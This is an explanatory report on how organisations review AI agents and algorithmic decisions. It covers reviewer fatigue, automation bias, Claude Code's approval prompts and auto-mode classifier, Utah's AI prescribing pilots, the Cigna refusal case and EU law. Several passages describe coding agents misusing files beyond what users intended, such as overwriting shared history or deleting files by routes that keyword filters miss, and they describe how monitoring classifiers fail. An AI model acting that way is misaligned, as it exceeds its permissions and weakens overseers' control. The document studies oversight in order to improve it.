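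The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. But the testers missed five in six dangerous commands even when fresh, so a lighter load would have solved only part of the problem. They had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was assessing its own product and used the results to justify asking people for fewer approvals.

Public complaints show how people respond to the load of reviewing outside a test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had misused files or could have done so. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label all 290, then checked its output. User review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80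 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval did not show what the command would do. A few reports had both faults. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

The 80 cases are mostly evidence that people avoid review rather than do it badly. Zhong and colleagues think users choose the setting that turns approvals off, nicknamed "YOLO", because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. The reports can't show how common this is, because people rarely file a complaint when an agent works properly or when they refuse a bad command in time. User review was a less frequent cause than the AI model (168 reports) or the software that runs its commands (218).

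Experienced users of Claude Code more often let the agent run and interrupt it when needed, but the agent can also ask for help. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and that it asks more often than people interrupt it. These questions direct a person's limited attention to the cases where the agent is unsure, but they don't help when it is confident and wrong.

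### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tests this idea in a simulation with no human reviewers. An automated guard scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on the number of reviews so far, n, and on a capacity, C:

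chance of catching it = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), once n exceeds C

The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of C reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, this happens at the 65th review. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions the guard should send to the reviewer.

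| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer does better with fewer cases, even though the guard then mistakenly allows some dangerous actions. But Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming the reviewer tires steadily and never recovers. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's fresh testers caught about one dangerous command in six. Organisations therefore shouldn't copy the 64%. To get their own figure, they need to measure how many faults their reviewers find at different workloads.

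### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose, and the doctor can override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

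Many of those overrides were correct. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode about 53%. They judged roughly half of the overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. An override rate therefore doesn't show whether doctors were right to ignore the alerts. Anthropic's 97% approval rate likewise doesn't show whether the approvals were correct, which is why the test with planted commands is more informative.

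*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder in a patient's visit made them about 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study found no evidence that a heavy workload had an effect by itself. If the same is true of people who review AI agents, an organisation should remove repetitive and pointless requests before it hires more reviewers.

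### Sending fewer cases to review

The obvious way to reduce the caseload is to set a stricter threshold for which cases reach reviewers. In the sample of tool calls that Anthropic studied in February, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If people had to approve only those, they would review eight of every 1,000 requests. But irreversible actions are hard to recognise in advance. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked the wording of a command and not its effect. For instance, a filter that blocks the standard command for deleting a file leaves many other ways to delete it.

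Departments often score their own projects, as they do in Canada, so a higher threshold for whole systems gives them more to gain from a slightly optimistic answer. Projects just below the threshold then get no review. The insurer could have its risk team re-score a few of these each quarter.

Another option is to make more actions reversible, so that people can review them together at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, users had to respond to fewer requests, and the agents succeeded as often as before. Reviewing actions at the end means users can't stop them before they begin. That is acceptable for an edited file but not for a leaked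 password, so the system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files.

An organisation can also give one standing approval to a group of similar cases. The insurer's review body might do a single review of agents that draft customer letters, then let any department use one within the same limits. It would then have no chance to notice if one department's letters were unusual, perhaps because they go to bereaved families. Standing approvals also tend to become too broad when tired people write them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking them. Many had allowed every program in a common programming language, which in practice permits almost anything.

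### Sampling finished decisions

The insurer already checks a sample of its agent's payments, since nobody could examine nearly 1,900 a week. Suppose staff check 100 a week, chosen at random, and always recognise a wrong payment. Under the review body's 2% limit, three or more errors in the sample lead to a new review. If the agent's true error rate is the expected 1%, this will happen by chance in about 8% of weeks. If the true rate has risen to 3%, it will happen in about 58% of weeks, so staff will probably notice within two weeks. In two weeks at that rate, the agent will make more than 100 wrong payments.

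Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a general decline, but it does little to protect any particular customer. It is especially likely to miss rare, serious errors. If one payment in 1,000 is disastrously wrong, a weekly sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including such a case. The insurer can improve those odds by checking more of the large or unusual payments, but it also needs to choose part of the sample at random to find errors it did not expect.

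### Automated first review

Anthropic uses software for most of the reviewing. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which an AI classifier decides whether the agent may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Actions that cannot change anything, and edits inside the project's folder, go ahead without the classifier. For the rest, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow a bad action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

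The classifier first runs a fast filter that blocks anything that looks suspicious, then a slower check that reconsiders what the filter blocked. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unwanted ones. Adding the slower check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions.

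In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the team's shared history. This is a mistake about the scope of a permission, which an approver is supposed to judge. Anthropic writes that the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

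Few people review carefully for long, however. In the study with paid testers, the classifier did much better than the people, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the detection rate to just 89.6%. A person who saw only a few difficult cases might add more, but the study didn't test this.

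The insurer could use software in the same way to check that a request file is complete, that its figures agree, and that the department has tested refusals separately from payments. The main drawback is that the review would lose independence. If the same company's model runs the agent and reviews it, both may miss the same errors, and no person would check the cases that neither flags. People should therefore review some randomly chosen cases even when the software finds nothing wrong.

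### More reviewers, or fewer systems

Hiring can greatly shorten waits when reviewers are working near capacity. With 9.9 requests arriving each week, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the mean time to a decision from ten weeks to just under one, and each case gets as much attention as before. But new reviewers cost money and take months to learn to recognise a bad request. They also judge cases differently from existing reviewers, so departments may start to look for a lenient one. And an organisation can start another hundred agents in an afternoon, much faster than it can hire people to review their requests.

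A cap on the number of running systems avoids that race. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable workload per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If each of the insurer's agents creates four hours of review a week and the reviewers have 20 hours in total, five agents would take up all of their time. A cap of four agents would leave a fifth of that time free, the same margin as in the queue with 8 arrivals.

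With the cap, the insurer loses whatever the fifth agent would have achieved. A department that cannot get a place may also be tempted to run an agent without telling anyone. Reid and colleagues describe a related bottleneck, in which many agents never get past the trial stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot fully describe in advance. The insurer should still keep a cap in reserve, because the other remedies all depend on a forecast of how much work the agents will create, and the cap protects the reviewers even if that forecast is wrong.

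### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying to relax review gradually in medicine. Normally only a licensed clinician may prescribe drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust such a rule for one product for a limited, supervised period, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency regulating the industry must take part. Under such an agreement, a startup called Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review.

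The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne. A patient answers questions about their medical history and scans their face with an app. The AI then scores the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). If its confidence is too low to recommend a treatment, the AI refers the patient to a doctor. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes some patients, including those who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system.

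| Patients | What a doctor checks | Form of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out | Per-action approval |
| 101 to 500 | Every prescription, afterwards | Standing approval, with full later review |
| 501 onwards | A sample, afterwards | Standing approval, with sampling |

In the second stage, doctors still look at every prescription, so they do no less work, but the patient no longer has to wait for them. The third stage reduces their workload. Making these changes separately is sensible because the state can see how the AI performs without prior approval while doctors are still checking every case.

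Accounts differ on how often doctors check prescriptions in the third stage. HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* also reports a monthly sample, plus any cases that raise concerns. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* and Bruce report a weekly sample. If the check is monthly, a fault that appears the day after one check could affect patients for a month before a doctor looks again.

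Nolla had already tested more than 10,000 cases, but its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, still called the first hundred patients "really critically important" (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). A hundred patients can reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If the doctors found no serious error among them, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could be as high as about 0.6%. NDTV Profit reports that the AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in Nolla's internal tests, and the company must now tell the state how often they agree. But two good doctors may choose different creams for the same patient, so someone has to read the disagreements and decide which ones were errors.

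This uncertainty is easier to accept because the possible harm is small. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients check in every week, and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Treating another skin disease as acne would be a worse mistake, and it might not show up as a side effect. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI tools can meet the standards needed to practise medicine on their own.

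In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Clinicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may approve any in that class by itself, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Counting by drug class is a good rule, because success with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of success with antidepressants. After those first 250, the company samples 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

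The state's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic, and in April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of objection. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is the state's reply. The board wanted the pilot suspended, but Utah kept it and removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees its reviews. This makes the later stages more credible, because someone besides the company's own doctors sees the sample.

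Nolla's stages depend on the number of patients, which measures how much evidence there is but not whether the results are good. Two other companies in Utah's programme, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This design is better because a regulator has to look at the results and can refuse. The insurer could combine the two by requiring a minimum number of cases, a maximum error rate and a signed approval before its agent moves to lighter review.

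### When delay is the danger

A slow review means a few more weeks of acne for most acne patients, but a military base waiting for permission to use a counter-drone system could be attacked in the meantime. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's 2026 memo on counter-drone defences, which ExecutiveGov described, therefore treats delay itself as a risk. It sets deadlines for decisions and requires officials to give reasons when they refuse.

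This corrects a bias toward delay. An official who approves a system that shoots down the wrong aircraft will face an inquiry, while one who leaves a request unanswered for six months probably won't. The commander can also use written reasons to see what to change, and a more senior officer can use them to judge whether the objection was serious.

But a deadline adds no capacity. If the insurer's reviewers take requests in order of arrival, about 2% of requests would miss a two-week deadline when 8 arrive each week, 37% when 9.5 arrive, and 82% when 9.9 arrive. Officials who must meet the deadline will have to spend less time on each request. If they must give written reasons for refusals but not for approvals, approving is also faster. Requiring short reasons for both would remove that incentive with little extra work.

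Any organisation that sets deadlines also has to decide what happens when one passes. Approving overdue requests automatically would put the least examined systems into use when reviewers are busiest, while automatic refusal would cause the delay that the deadline was meant to prevent. For the insurer, the best rule is probably to send overdue requests to the chief operating officer with a list of what nobody has examined yet. He can then lend the review body more staff, approve a smaller trial that is easy to reverse, or tell the department to wait.

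## When is approval only a formality, and how can one tell?

With more staff and realistic deadlines, the insurer's reviewers would have time to examine each request, but they might still approve requests without examining them. An approval is perfunctory if the reviewer did not examine the request in a way that could have led to refusal. Perfunctory and careful approvals look the same on file, so an organisation has to search for the perfunctory ones.

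*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and others require that a person be able to overrule the machine. The strictest demand "meaningful" oversight, in which the person also understands the algorithm and weighs other information, but none defines the term. Green concludes that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. He adds that a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look safe and then takes the blame for its errors, even though senior officials chose the algorithm.

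Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. His criticism therefore applies directly to per-action approval, including the human decision that Canada's 2023 text required at Levels III and IV. Bodies that give standing approvals work more slowly but face most of the same pressures.

### Why rested reviewers still approve too easily

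Tired reviewers miss more, but even fresh ones are prone to automation bias, relying on the system instead of checking for themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the instruments.

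Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists who classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

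Bad cases are also rare, and people are poor at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. So as an AI system improves, its remaining errors become harder to catch. Its reviewers also get less practice, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983.

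Even a diligent reviewer can be misled if the applicant wrote the file. The insurer's claims department correctly reported an error rate of 1%, but only the statistician thought to look at refusals separately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem with coding agents, which write the plans that developers review. Experienced developers often treat a plan as a faithful account of what the agent will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

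Adding a second person may not help, because each person can rely on the other. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews overlooked as many problems as people working alone. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still missed problems that the computer had not reported.

Some reviewers approve decisions they know are wrong, perhaps because a manager has promised the system to a customer or because refusing would mean a week of arguments with colleagues. In the worst case, the reviewer has no practical power to refuse. NaviHealth, owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. In 2023, it told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction or risk discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's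 *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The newsletter is critical of insurers, and the lawsuit is ongoing. But if its account is right, more time or training would have made little difference to those staff.

### What happens when people oversee algorithms

The research that Green reviewed shows that people sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes overrule them wrongly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they really were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

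Two experiments from 2025 support this pessimism. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre studied 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair.

In the other experiment, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*) gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already trained in using AI. Half the doctors got sound advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. Part of that gap comes from the loss of good advice,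 so the gap overstates how much the errors misled the doctors.

The results in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) are more encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians on diagnostic problems. Those who worked with an AI that compared its opinion with theirs scored 82% to 85%, against 75% for those with ordinary reference tools. But the AI alone scored 90%, so the study doesn't show that the clinicians improved the AI's decisions, which oversight would have to do.

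*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The best evidence that oversight can work comes from a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the details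 of the call and could look up the family's records.

This suggests that reviewers are most useful when they know something the system does not. The manager who confirms the insurer's refusals will add little if she reads only the agent's summary, but she could catch far more mistakes by looking at the photographs or phoning the customer.

### The Cigna case

The best-documented dispute about approval as a formality involves a fairly simple computer system. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), used by Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The system checks whether Cigna covers a test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, a company doctor signs off on the refusal. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds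 on each.

Former Cigna doctors said they signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Each doctor received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed the refusal of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

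Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screening and that nobody is denied care, since the review happens after treatment. *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* (Hilton) reports that the company later described PxDx as an industry-standard check that is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

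Cigna's defence has some force. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the file may have nothing to decide, and what matters is whether Cigna's list of tests and diagnoses is right. But in that case Cigna should have carefully reviewed the list and approved it for all the cases it covered, and should not have presented each refusal as a doctor's decision.

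Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits. The judge also found that the PxDx algorithm had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. But he let other claims proceed, because letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. A court must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the judge did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved this way.

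By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent 3 million members. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027.

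### What EU law counts as human involvement

In the EU, a signature like those at Cigna could determine whether a decision is legal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

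Under the 2018 *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone click a button. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in blocking certain drivers' accounts.

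The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

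The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank could not explain it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

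Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that people at the banks made no difference, because they nearly always followed the score. That fairly describes the outcome, but the court did not say how much human involvement would have been enough. Its reasoning also relied on the agency and the bank being separate, so it is less certain that the ruling covers a company whose own employee confirms its AI's output. The 2018 guidelines are therefore more useful to the insurer.

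The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, but the existing article still applies for now. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the change would abandon the general ban. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026)). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

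### Why a high approval rate proves little

As Green notes, European and British guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a reasonable warning sign but a poor test, because the better the system is, the less approval rates differ between careful and careless reviewers. If 98% of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and a careless one approves 100%.

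A run of approvals has to be long before it suggests that review is only a formality. If 2% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of rightly approving 30 requests in a row. The chance falls below 5% only at 149 straight approvals. This calculation also depends on knowing the share of bad requests, which is usually what the organisation wants to find out.

A lower approval rate can be just as misleading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are bad. One reviewer finds and refuses all 20. Another refuses 20 requests at random and catches an average of 0.4 bad requests. Both approve 98% of requests. If managers set a target for refusals, reviewers can meet it by refusing requests at random.

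### Better measures

Review time is most useful for identifying approvals that were too quick. If a careful person needs ten minutes to check one of the insurer's refusals, the day's 27 take four and a half hours. A manager who confirms them all in nine minutes cannot have examined them. The judge in the Cigna case reasoned similarly that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. A long review time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also wait before clicking.

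A review body's questions and conditions help show whether its approval is only a formality. A question about something missing from the file shows that someone read the file, and a condition that changes the system shows that the review had an effect. Counting questions would reward trivial ones, so an auditor should look at what each question or condition led to. If the body attaches the same three conditions to every request, it is probably using a template.

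Having two people judge the same case separately gives a number, but an easily misread one. If each approves 98% of cases at random, they will agree 96% of the time by chance (0.98² + 0.02²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each refuse 20 of the same 1,000 cases, including ten that both refuse. They agree on 98% of cases. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49. Counting shared refusals is often simpler. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 shared refusals, far fewer than ten, so the reviewers are responding to something in the cases. They may still share a mistake, especially if both saw the same AI recommendation.

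Later reversals show that some decisions were wrong, but not how many. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the Cigna refusals that customers appealed were overturned. Suppose customers appeal 5 of every 100 refusals and win 4. Then at least 4% of the refusals were wrong, but the figure could be as high as 99%, because the 95 that weren't appealed could all be wrong too. Some reversals also happen because the patient supplies new information, so they don't show that the first reviewer was careless.

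In 2023, private Medicare plans for older and disabled Americans refused 3.2 million requests for treatment. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the time, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Appeals therefore overturned roughly one refusal in ten. They cannot measure how often a plan pays when it should have refused, because nobody appeals against those payments. The insurer already samples payments at random and should do the same for confirmed refusals.

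### Seeded cases

The most direct measure is a seeded case, a test case with a known fault placed among real ones. Airport X-ray software does this by adding a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag and recording whether the screener notices. Anthropic did the same when it planted dangerous commands among its paid testers' permission requests.

Suppose the insurer plants one wrongful refusal a day among those awaiting confirmation, and after 30 days the manager has caught them all. That is a good result, but she may have been lucky. If her true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 30 cases is (1 − m)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

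m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

She could still be missing almost one faulty case in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of seeded cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, here 10%.

| Seeded cases, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate | Time needed at one per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60 weeks |

If she misses 3 of the 30, the best estimate of her miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 24%. Small tests are therefore useful for exposing very careless reviewers, but not for confirming that a reviewer is excellent. Pooling several reviewers' results gives an answer sooner, but if most of them are careful, the combined result can conceal one person who approves everything.

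The calculation assumes that seeded faults are as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers cannot tell which cases are seeded. Someone outside the claims department should write the seeded cases, ideally by adapting mistakes the agent has made. The test also needs sound cases, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every seeded fault. The insurer should tell reviewers that it seeds cases but not when, and its software must stop a seeded refusal from reaching a customer.

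Seeding faults can improve reviewers as well as measure them, because they then see faults more often. Wolfe and colleagues found in a 2007 follow-up to their search experiments that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced later misses.

Seeding fake requests works less well for standing approvals. A review body that spends two hours on each request would need 60 hours to examine 30 fake ones, which is three weeks of its working time. At one fake request per quarter, it would take seven and a half years to get through 30. An occasional fake request is still useful practice, but the evidence has to come mainly from the questions the body asks, the conditions it sets and what later happens to the systems it approved.

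### Do the remedies work?

There is some evidence for requiring written reasons. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that people think more carefully if they know from the start that they must justify a decision to someone whose opinion they don't know and who cares how they reached it. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to say it. The insurer's reviewers should therefore expect questions about their reasons from an auditor, not only from a chief operating officer who hopes to cut costs. Each reason should also cite a fact that the reviewer checked outside the applicant's file, because an AI system could otherwise write convincing reasons for a case that nobody had opened.

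Making people judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first opinion someone sees pulls their own towards it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down. Its 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who were slowed down followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that listens to its users may remove them. In Everett and colleagues' study, whether the clinician or the AI went first made no significant difference.

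The insurer would struggle to use this remedy, because its manager sees only refusals and so already knows what the agent recommended. The insurer could hide the recommendations and mix in an equal number of claims that the agent wants to pay. But the manager's daily caseload would then double to 54, about nine hours' work at ten minutes each, so the insurer would need a second person. Adding only five such claims would be cheaper, but the manager could then guess that the agent had recommended refusal and usually be right.

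Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to keep them attentive, though they did not test this. Rotation also breaks up friendships between reviewers and the departments they check. But a newcomer knows less and may rely more on the applicant's file. Assigning cases at random among experienced reviewers would keep their knowledge and still prevent a department from always getting the same reviewer.

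An assigned opponent argues against every request, which makes disagreement easier for everyone else. But people can tell when someone is only playing a part. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a person who really disagreed improved a group's thinking more than one who had been told to disagree. The insurer could instead give the opponent two days with a copy of the agent and ask for an insurance claim that the agent gets wrong. The agent's mistake would be evidence whether or not the opponent really objected to the request.

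Personal liability is the harshest remedy. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested a milder version and found that students made fewer automation errors when told they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But if reviewers face legal liability for every bad approval and for no bad refusal, their safest choice is to refuse everything. Liability also doesn't help staff who cannot refuse, and could make them the scapegoats Green describes. It would be fairer to hold reviewers responsible for failing to examine a case, and managers responsible for targets that make examination impossible.

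All these remedies can become routine. Reviewers can copy their reasons from the last case, enter a quick guess before the recommendation appears, or let the opponent repeat the same three worries each month. Adding another form won't solve this. Some remedies still work when nobody is enthusiastic about them, such as a payment system that blocks every unconfirmed refusal. For the others, an organisation can compare how many seeded faults reviewers catch with and without the remedy, and drop it if there is no difference.

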